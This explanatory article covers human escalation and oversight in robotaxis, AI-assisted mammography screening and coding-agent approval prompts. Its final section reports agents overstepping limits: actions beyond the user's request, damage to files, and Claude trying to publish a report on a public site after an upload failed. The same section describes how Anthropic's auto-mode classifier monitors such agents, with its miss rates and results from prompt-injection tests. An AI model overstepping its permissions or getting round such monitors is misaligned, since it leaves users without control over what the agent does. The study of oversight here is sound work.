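Waymo told the CPUC that a sudden increase in requests about dark traffic signals now triggers an internal alert. Its staff can also mark an area as having a blackout, and the system passes this information to the cars. Chinmay Jain, a product director at the company, said that cars in a marked area "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights, according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

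In the invented queue, this change clears the backlog fastest. It also removes a safety check from junctions where traffic may be chaotic. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars usually handle dark signals well, but assistants approved some of those crossings. It would help to know how often an assistant told a car not to go. If that almost never happened, the check added delay and very little safety.

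Waymo also told the supervisors that it had given its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for prioritizing urgent problems. It would not disclose the ratio of assistants to cars or say when it would have more capacity. Without that information, nobody outside the company can estimate how it would cope with another citywide emergency.

Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University who has advised the US road safety regulator, told Reuters that companies need backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. An earthquake would be a harder test than the blackout because it could damage roads and mobile networks at the same time, and a setting for dark traffic lights would not cover a collapsed wall.

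### The stalls of July and November 2026

The next large stall in San Francisco came after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, when crowds and road closures trapped Waymo cars in heavy traffic near the Golden Gate Bridge. Some stood still so long that their batteries ran flat. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reports around a dozen affected cars, while The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* reports dozens. Waymo's staff and the fire department took several hours to get through the jam and remove the cars, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026).

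A stopped electric car keeps using power for its computers, sensors and heating or cooling, so a stop that is safe for ten minutes can become a breakdown after several hours. A remote assistant can't recharge the battery. The remedy would have been to send cars with low batteries away before the fireworks ended, or to keep them out of the area.

Heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco on 18 November, and several Waymo cars stopped at junctions and in the road. One stood in a flooded crosswalk while other drivers went round it, and another told its passenger to stay inside. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo paused the service at about 11 am.

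Waymo had made the opposite mistake earlier in the year. In May it recalled 3,791 vehicles after one of them drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas, and it tightened its restrictions for bad weather. TuttoTech's *Waymo sospende i robotaxi a San Francisco dopo numerosi blocchi* (2026), an Italian report, suggests that Waymo chose to have its cars stop when they can't tell whether a flooded road is passable. If so, it accepted more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed errors. A car that blocks a junction is much better than one that is swept away with a passenger inside. But a sensor on the roof can't easily measure how deep the water is, so making the cars more or less cautious won't solve the problem on its own.

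Waymo acted earlier before the next storms, pausing its Bay Area service at 4 am on Monday 23 November after discussing the forecast with the mayor's office for several days. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads". Pausing in advance keeps the cars in their depots and out of the water, and lets riders make other plans. But it only works for trouble that someone can forecast, which excludes most fires and all earthquakes.

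### What the safety figures count

Waymo told the supervisors that its cars have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death in San Francisco than human drivers. According to SlashGear, the figure compares Waymo's cars with average human drivers in the same cities over the same distance. That average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so the advantage over a sober professional is probably smaller, but a reduction of that size would still save many people from serious harm.

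The figure comes from the company and covers only crashes. It wouldn't include a robotaxi delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes, even if the patient got worse. Videos of stuck cars can't show how many crashes were avoided, so a city deciding how many robotaxis to accept needs both kinds of evidence.

Rare problems add up in a large fleet. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports that Waymo now has more than 4,000 cars and provides about 500,000 paid rides a week. If one ride in 10,000 ended with a car blocking a road, it would happen about 50 times a week. *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the investigation also found that calls from San Francisco's traffic centre to Waymo about a stalled car take about 20 minutes on average. The average has shown no sign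 of falling since 2024.

### California, US and UN rules

San Francisco can't regulate robotaxis itself. In California, that power belongs to the CPUC and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

California now lets officials tell driverless cars to keep out of an emergency area, and since July 2026 police have been able to issue citations to the companies that operate them. Bilal Mahmood, the supervisor who called the March hearing, said that the law gives companies 30 seconds to respond, compared with the 50 minutes city staff had spent on hold. From 2028 the state will also fine companies whose robotaxis obstruct emergency vehicles, according to TuttoTech. Fines would give Waymo a financial reason to hire more assistants, because the company would pay for some of the delays that now fall on the city.

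SFMTA has asked state regulators to go further by requiring emergency plans that grow with fleet size, making companies test them in exercises with local agencies, and publishing the time, place and duration of stops. Publishing the data seems easiest to justify, since the stops happen on public roads and the city has to work around them.

The DMV can also restrict where the software may drive. In November 2026 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways after three of them drove into a construction zone. In a separate incident the next day, a Waymo car tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. The ban stays in force until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problems (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo suspended its commercial freeway rides in every market. These cars failed to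 stop when they should have, so a rule that simply discouraged stopping would have made the problem worse.

The federal government has relied mainly on recalls and persuasion in these cases. In July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration wrote to driverless-car companies about vehicles that had driven through emergency scenes and obstructed ambulances. It urged them to find solutions and said it would arrange meetings to make sure they did. Cummings had argued after the blackout that the federal government should regulate remote operations and require backup capacity.

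UN Regulation 157, which many countries outside the United States apply, is more specific about safe stops. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while a driver sits behind the wheel. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It switches on its hazard lights and slows down, usually at no more than 4 metres per second squared, and it may stop in its own lane. The regulation offers little guidance on remote assistance because it was written for cars with a driver on board who can help.

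## Referring uncertain scans to radiologists

Escalation suits breast screening better than driving because an X-ray can wait a day for a radiologist, whereas a car waiting for a human can block the road. Screening programmes invite healthy women for regular breast X-rays, or mammograms, to find cancers before they cause symptoms. According to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, but several countries struggle to do this because experienced breast radiologists are scarce. Most scans are normal, and only about six in every 1,000 women have cancer.

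AI software could read some scans and refer the rest to radiologists. Whether this helps depends on which scans it refers and how well the radiologists read them.

### Selective prediction

The simplest rule is to refer every scan on which the software isn't confident enough. Researchers call this selective prediction. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe it with a model f, a confidence score κ and a threshold θ. For an input x, the output is

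f(x) if κ(x) ≥ θ, and "don't know" otherwise.

Coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If a model answers 600 of 1,000 scans and gets 12 of them wrong, its coverage is 60% and its selective risk is 2%. Raising θ usually lowers both.

Geifman and El-Yaniv also wrote a procedure for choosing the threshold θ. The developer sets a maximum error rate and an acceptable chance of exceeding it. The program ranks a few thousand labelled examples by confidence and searches for a threshold that keeps the error rate below the limit, with a margin in case the sample is unrepresentative. They tested it on a network that classifies small photographs into ten categories and gets about 6.5% wrong when it classifies every image. With a 1% limit, the network still classified 79% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a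 5% limit, it classified 96%.

The guarantee holds only if new inputs resemble the labelled examples, so a hospital that buys a different X-ray machine may lose it.

A model can also be confident and wrong. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real models with an ideal one that ranks all its right answers above all its wrong ones. If the ideal model is right on 90% of inputs, it makes no errors when it answers only its top-ranked 80% (80% coverage), and at 95% coverage its accuracy is 90/95, or 94.7%. Real models fall short of this, partly because some inputs are ambiguous.

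Developers often rescale a model's confidence scores to match its actual accuracy. Rabanser and Papernot show that this barely helps selective prediction. If rescaling changes one scan's score from 0.99 to 0.90 and another's from 0.95 to 0.80, their order stays the same, so the model will answer the same scans at any given coverage. Rescaling is still useful for the expected-cost rule, which uses the probability itself.

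### Learning to defer

Selective prediction takes no account of the person who receives the scan. It may refer an image that a radiologist finds even harder than the software does. A method called learning to defer also estimates how likely the expert is to be right. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that the rule with the fewest wrong final answers is to refer x if

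max P(Y = y | x) ≤ P(M = Y | x).

Y is the true answer and M is the expert's answer. The left side is the chance that the model's best answer y is right, and the right side is the chance that the expert is right on a case like x. If an error counts as a loss of 1 and using the expert's time counts as a loss of c, the system should refer a case only when the expert's chance of being right exceeds the model's by at least c.

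These invented cases show how the two rules differ, with a 90% threshold for selective prediction and no charge for the expert's time:

| Model's chance of being right | Radiologist's chance | Selective prediction | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 95% | Answer | Answer |
| 92% | 98% | Answer | Refer |
| 70% | 90% | Refer | Refer |
| 70% | 65% | Refer | Answer |

Mozannar and Sontag also train the model and the referral rule together, so that the model can concentrate on cases where the expert is weak. Their example uses a model that can only separate two categories with a straight line. The data come from two groups of patients, and the expert classifies the larger group perfectly. A model trained alone fits one line to both groups and separates the categories well in neither. Joint training lets the referral rule send the larger group to the expert, so the model can fit its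 line to the smaller group properly.

This method needs records of the expert's past answers and a good estimate of when the expert is right. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (2024) credits Verma and Nalisnick with a 2022 training method that improves this estimate. But past answers may be a poor guide if the expert's work changes, for instance if the expert now receives only difficult scans.

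### MASAI: one radiologist or two

The MASAI trial in Sweden used AI more cautiously, to decide how many radiologists would read each scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its latest results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists.

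The software gave each scan a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, so the software never cleared a scan alone. It also marked suspicious areas in the image, according to Lund University.

An interim analysis of the trial's first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (*Augmentation or erosion?*). *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in the full trial the rates were 6.4 and 5.0, and radiologists did 44.2% less reading with AI.

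Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have harmed the patient. The January 2026 results therefore focus on interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one. Radiologists missed some of these cancers, and others grew quickly after a normal scan.

The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the other group had 1.76. That is 12% fewer, with an uncertainty range from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand that up to 20% more would count as no worse, so the trial met its target. This is strong evidence that the reduction in reading didn't cause a large rise in missed cancers, but it doesn't establish that AI prevented any. The researchers acknowledge that the trial was too small to show superiority (quoted in Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

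Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity could rise simply because AI finds more harmless cancers, which add to the number found without reducing the number missed. However, the gain appeared in invasive cancers and not in those that hadn't spread into surrounding tissue, so harmless cancers probably don't explain all of it.

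MASAI combined two changes: the choice of one or two readers and the marks on the image. A programme that adopted only the first would save radiologists' time but might not find more cancers.

The threshold also needs checking after software updates, because the same score can mean slightly different things in different versions. In a retrospective comparison on scans from Norway, the older version of the software used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of cancers found at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. Both gave it to about 45% of interval cancers.

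### PRAIM: two radiologists, with tags and warnings

In the German PRAIM study, two radiologists still read every scan, and each could choose whether to use viewing software with AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the study's results for 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Several of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

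The software tagged the least suspicious scans, 59% of those in the AI group, as normal. If a radiologist judged a highly suspicious scan to be normal, a "safety net" warning appeared and showed where to look again. The radiologist then decided whether to change the assessment.

After statistical adjustment, the AI group had 6.7 detected cancers per 1,000 women and the control group had 5.7, an increase of 17.6% (plausible range 5.7% to 30.8%). Radiologists called back slightly fewer women in the AI group for further tests, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. The warning appeared for 2,233 scans in the AI group. Radiologists accepted it for 1,077 of them, and doctors then diagnosed 204 cancers.

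The detection rates were much closer before the adjustment, at 6.4 and 6.0. Some radiologists used the AI viewer to read the scans tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the others, so the control group had a disproportionate share of suspicious scans. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by comparing scans that had similar chances of going to either viewer. Their checks support the correction, which a randomised trial like MASAI would not need.

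More than half of the extra cancers found in PRAIM were early ones that hadn't spread into surrounding tissue. Detection of these rose by 68%, compared with 8% for invasive cancers. Some of the early cancers might never have caused harm, and the study hadn't followed the women long enough to count interval cancers.

### CoDoC: scans that no radiologist reads

In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) simulated a system in which AI clears some scans alone. Their system, CoDoC, works with an existing diagnostic model without changing it, which helps when regulators or the manufacturer don't allow a hospital to modify the model.

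CoDoC learns from past scans, using the model's confidence score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis for each. It estimates whether the model or the clinicians did better at each score, given a chosen balance between missed cancers and false alarms. Cancers are rare, so it smooths the estimates across nearby scores. In use, it refers a scan to clinicians if the score falls in the range where they did better. The model decides on all the others, including which women to call back.

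The researchers tested CoDoC on old scans from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months:

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

At the setting that reduces false alarms, human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per scan, so radiologists would have seen about a third of the scans. Dvijotham and colleagues write in their abstract that false alarms fell by 25%, but the specificities in the table imply about 21%.

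CoDoC improved three of five commercial systems that check chest X-rays from Bangladesh for tuberculosis, but not the two most accurate. Those two hardly improved even when the referral rule could use up to ten separate ranges of scores and was trained on the test answers. At almost every level of confidence, the AI was already at least as good a choice as the radiologist, so referral could add little.

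CoDoC can also help at screening centres whose scans the AI model wasn't trained on. At one such centre in the US, sensitivity was 48.3% for the AI alone, 50.0% for the radiologists and 56.9% for CoDoC. But the referral rule first had to be trained on local scans with known outcomes, which a new screening centre may not have.

None of these tests affected a patient's care, and Google DeepMind (2023) describes the medical setting as "hypothetical". The radiologists had read the scans as part of their normal work, with the easy ones mixed in, so the tests don't measure how well they would read only the referred scans.

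The studies differ in how much they left to the AI:

| Study | Type of evidence | Did AI clear scans alone? | Human readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Randomised trial | No | One or two, depending on the AI's score |
| PRAIM | Observational study | No | Two for every scan |
| CoDoC | Simulation on past scans | Yes | None unless CoDoC referred the scan |

### What clearing scans does to the number of cancers found

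Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women, of whom 60 have cancer. The AI clears 6,000 scans, including three with cancer, and refers the other 4,000, including 57 with cancer, to radiologists. The radiologists find 85% of the cancers in the scans they read.

If they read everything, they find 51 cancers. If they read only the referred scans, they find about 48. The AI missed only three cancers in 6,000 scans, but the programme as a whole does worse unless the radiologists improve. To break even, they have to find 51 of the 57, or about 89%. In general, if radiologists find a share r of cancers and the AI clears a share m, the rate they need on the referred scans is

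r / (1 − m) = 0.85 / 0.95 ≈ 0.89.

An 85% detection rate is generous. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports about 70% for the German programme between 2011 and 2016. At that rate, radiologists would find 42 cancers by reading every scan and 40 by reading only the referrals. They would need to detect about 74% of the cancers in the referrals to find 42 that way.

The example also assumes that the three cleared cancers are as easy for radiologists to see as the rest. If the AI tends to miss the same faint cancers that radiologists miss, clearing them does less harm.

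PRAIM suggests that the overlap is large. Only 20 of the 1,679 cancers that radiologists found in the AI group were in scans tagged as normal, compared with 25 of 1,202 in the control group. If the AI had cleared every scan it tagged as normal, the programme would have missed 1% to 2% of the cancers it found, or at most about one of the 51 in the example. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that automatic clearing would have reduced the study's gain in detection only from 17.6% to 16.7%, and that the share of women called back would have been 15% lower than in the control group.

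It is harder to say whether radiologists would do better on referred scans. They would have more time per scan, and cancer would be more common, at 14 in 1,000 instead of 6. But hours of difficult scans with no easy ones in between could tire them. In MASAI, sensitivity was about 9% higher with AI in relative terms, more than the roughly 5% needed in the example. However, MASAI's radiologists also had the marks on the images, and they still read every scan.

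The share of reading time saved would be smaller than the share of scans cleared. In PRAIM, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on a scan tagged as normal and 67 seconds on any other. At those speeds, clearing 60% of the scans would save about 47% of the reading time.

### Automation bias

Having a radiologist read every scan is a weak safeguard if the radiologist simply agrees with the software. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each scan, and some of its suggestions were wrong. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* gives the share of ratings that the radiologists got right:

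| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time when the AI suggested a wrong one. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* reports that the inexperienced radiologists typically rated the AI's accuracy at nine out of ten and their own skill at two. They were also much more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in practice would mean needless tests for healthy women.

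These figures probably exaggerate the effect on patients. Choosing the exact category is harder than deciding whether to call a woman back, and a rating that is one category off may lead to the same decision. The radiologists also knew that no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

PRAIM provides weak evidence of the same bias in real screening. Among scans that the AI tagged as normal, radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 0.23 in the control group. Radiologists in the AI group may have looked less carefully when they saw the tag. But the numbers are small (20 cancers and 25), and some radiologists switched to their usual software for suspicious scans, which would have moved cancers into the control group. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may usefully exploit automation bias by making radiologists less likely to call back healthy women.

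The safety net in PRAIM is meant to limit the bias by showing its warning only after the radiologist has reached a judgement, so the software can't influence the first look. Radiologists rejected more than half of the warnings, so they weren't just following the machine. Delaying the warning seems to be the most promising remedy, although the study didn't compare it with showing the warning from the start.

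Dratsch suggested other remedies to RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America. Software could show how probable each output is, and hospitals could teach radiologists how the system reaches its outputs and make them feel accountable for their own decisions. The mammogram experiment tested none of these. Displaying a probability could even make the bias worse when the software assigns a high probability to a wrong output.

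Trying to correct clinicians' overreliance on AI can make them rely on it too little. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, in *Calibrating Reliance*, call the first problem misuse and the second disuse. A radiologist who has learned to distrust the software may dismiss a correct warning about a cancer. Screening programmes could measure both problems by occasionally mixing in old scans with known outcomes, some of them paired with wrong AI suggestions. The same test would suit people who approve a software agent's actions all day.

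### Articles 14 and 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act deals with automation bias directly. Article 14 requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
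- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

On automation bias, Article 14 only requires a supplier to make it possible for radiologists to stay aware of the problem, and awareness alone may not change much. The article sets no limit on how often radiologists may follow a wrong suggestion.

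Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, secure against attack and as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Suppliers may achieve this resilience through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, but the article does not require such plans in every case.

In PRAIM and MASAI, a radiologist reads every scan and can easily override the AI. If the software cleared scans alone, nobody would see the individual results, so people would have to oversee it by checking samples and tracking outcomes, which are both slow. In the worked example, a sample of 600 of the 6,000 cleared scans would contain an average of 0.3 cancers, far too few to reveal a problem. Tracking outcomes is slow because interval cancers can take two years to appear.

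If the software breaks down, a screening programme can fall back on having two radiologists read each scan, but only if it still employs enough radiologists. A programme that had cut its reading workload by 44%, as MASAI did, and reduced its staff to match would have about 79% more reading to do. It would build up a backlog, as Waymo's remote assistants did.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed these duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first is for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, and the second is for AI in products that already need safety certification under other EU laws. Software that reads mammograms is a medical device, so it should fall under the 2028 date.

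## Asking the user to approve an agent's actions

Supervising a coding agent is a little like reading screening mammograms, because nearly everything is harmless and the reviewer has to spot the rare exception. But radiologists are paid to look for cancers, while programmers see an agent's requests as interruptions to other work.

The request is usually an approval prompt. Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a failing test. The agent reads some files, which needs no permission, and then proposes a command to install a missing package. The software pauses and displays the command. If the user allows it, the command runs and the agent carries on; otherwise, the agent has to find another way or stop. Claude Code worked like this by default until August 2026.

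### How often users approve

Users accept 93% of Claude Code's approval prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Neither figure proves that people have stopped reading, because if only one command in 1,000 is harmful, an attentive user who denies only the harmful ones will approve 99.9%. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which may mean they read plans more carefully, but a plan also contains more to disagree with.

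Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence that they find them tiring. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips every prompt, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

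Some prompts are also impossible to judge. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but the script can contain any command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. In 31 of these, the prompt showed a command without showing what it would do to the files, and in 80 the user had switched on automatic approval (a few reports involved both).

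Experienced users manually approve fewer actions and interrupt more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over the same range, the share of turns in which the user interrupted Claude rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a move from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That may be right, but users most often interrupted to supply technical context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Users also can't interrupt in time to stop a command that deletes a database in one second.

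Claude also stops on its own to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it asks more often than users interrupt it. But only 11% of its stops were to get approval for an action, compared with 35% to offer a choice between approaches. Claude classified the reasons itself, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments.

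### What rare harm does to attention

If a programmer gets 100 approval prompts a day and spends 8 seconds on each, the prompts take up about 13 minutes of the day. Eight seconds is realistic, since *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that people took 142.1 seconds on average to decide on 18 actions. A hundred prompts is also plausible. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), each instruction to Claude Code sets off about ten actions and a typical session has about four such instructions, so a few sessions can involve 100 actions, although many of them need no approval.

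If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, the programmer sees a harmful one every ten working days. Someone who stops reading the prompts saves 13 minutes a day, and on nine days out of ten nothing bad happens. People probably won't stay alert under these conditions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reviews earlier research on software warnings, which found that people pay less attention to repeated warnings over time.

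Anthropic paid a research vendor to measure the effect on 1,053 professional testers. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session. After 50 or more prompts, which the programmer in the example would reach by lunchtime, it was about 5%.

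Reviewing 1,000 prompts at 8 seconds each takes about 2.2 hours. If one prompt in 1,000 is for a harmful command and the user catches 13.6% of harmful commands, the user spends about 16 hours reviewing for each one caught. At a 5% catch rate, that rises to 44 hours. Sixteen hours of review is worthwhile to stop a command that would wipe a company's records, but not one that would overwrite a scratch file.

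The catch rate on real projects is probably higher, since the testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers, which would explain part of the decline. And Anthropic benefits commercially if people let its agent run longer.

### An experiment without a vendor

Yan's experiment, which had no company sponsor, involved 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a language model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven unrequested ones. A third group first set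 standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

| Group | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions approved when prompted | Unrequested actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided everything | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| Model filtered first | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| Wrote own rules | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

Fatigue can't explain much of this, because 18 prompts are too few to wear anyone out. Cutting the number to ten didn't make people noticeably more careful, even though seven of the ten concerned something they hadn't requested.

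The people who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until a moment when they tended to say yes. Participants approved 24 of the 56 prompts they received about things they had earlier said the assistant should never do. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

Unrequested actions aren't always harmful. For example, most participants were happy for the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight. The experiment also involved no real money or messages. It shows how readily people approve a plausible request, but not how their attention changes over weeks of use.

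### Letting a classifier decide

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a classifier replaces the user for most decisions. Anthropic describes the procedure:

1. Actions on a fixed list of harmless ones, such as reading and searching files, go ahead. So do commands that the user has specifically allowed, but auto mode ignores very broad permissions, such as one to run any Python script.
2. Edits inside the project folder go ahead, because the user can review them later through version control.
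3. A classifier checks everything else. A quick first pass gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, a slower second pass reasons through the case and makes the final decision.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get round the block.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it ends the run.

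The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something dangerous. It doesn't receive the contents of files or web pages either, so instructions an attacker planted there can't reach it directly.

False alarms are tolerable when the agent can try again after a block, because each one usually wastes a single attempt and doesn't interrupt anybody. But the agent may look for another way to do something the user didn't want at all. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that this can feel like overreach when the objection was to the aim rather than the method. The second approach can also be worse than the first. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked that attempt and asked the user what to do.

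### How often the classifier is wrong

The published measurements come from Anthropic or from firms working with it:

| What went wrong | Measured by | Sample | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked a harmless action | Anthropic | 10,000 real actions from staff use | 0.4% |
| Allowed an action that exceeded the user's request | Anthropic | 52 real cases | 17% |
| Allowed an attempt to send data outside | Anthropic | 1,000 synthetic cases | 5.7% |
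| Allowed a planted dangerous command | Vendor paid by Anthropic | 1,053 commands | 11% |
| Allowed a synthetic attack, after improvements | Apollo Research, with Anthropic | Three sets of attacks | 7% |

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for everyday use, but also the least certain. It is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The first pass alone missed 6.6% of these cases but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second pass nearly eliminated the false alarms but let more dangerous actions through.

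If one action in 1,000 is harmful, these rates imply 83 correct blocks and about 400 false alarms per 100,000 actions. A person who had to handle every block would soon stop taking them seriously, but here the agent handles nearly all of them.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good. Yan cites an outside stress test, AmPermBench, which also found misses when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

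The classifier still looks much better than a typical user. In the test with 1,053 people, it blocked 937 of the dangerous commands. The testers stopped only six that it would have allowed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users had chosen their own mode and another model graded the harm.

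The engineering post calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### OpenAI's boundary

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can rely on a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Codex runs actions inside the sandbox without a prompt and asks the user to approve only those that would cross its boundary. Ordinary software can enforce that boundary without guessing what the user meant.

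A sandbox doesn't protect what is inside it, however, so the agent can still ruin the project it is working on. Anthropic argues that sandboxes also take a lot of upkeep, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, similarly always requires the user's approval before the agent writes outside the project folders in the user's home directory, partly because the agent could otherwise change its own permission settings.

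Codex also has an automatic reviewer called Auto-review. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both companies' agents against instructions planted in material the agent reads, with 720 attempts on each model. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 42 (5.83%) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But even with no permission checks, an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models, so the test is weak evidence about auto mode. Auto-review made more difference, since 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol without it. OpenAI has since released a new version.

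### Asking only about irreversible actions

A simple way to reduce prompts is to ask only about actions that nobody could undo. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its API are irreversible. If that held for a programmer whose agent takes 400 actions a day, the programmer would see about three prompts a day, and could spend two minutes on each in half the time that 100 quick approvals take. Harmful actions would also make up a larger share of the prompts. Of 1,000 actions, eight would be irreversible, and if one harmful action was among those eight, the user would need to refuse one prompt in eight.

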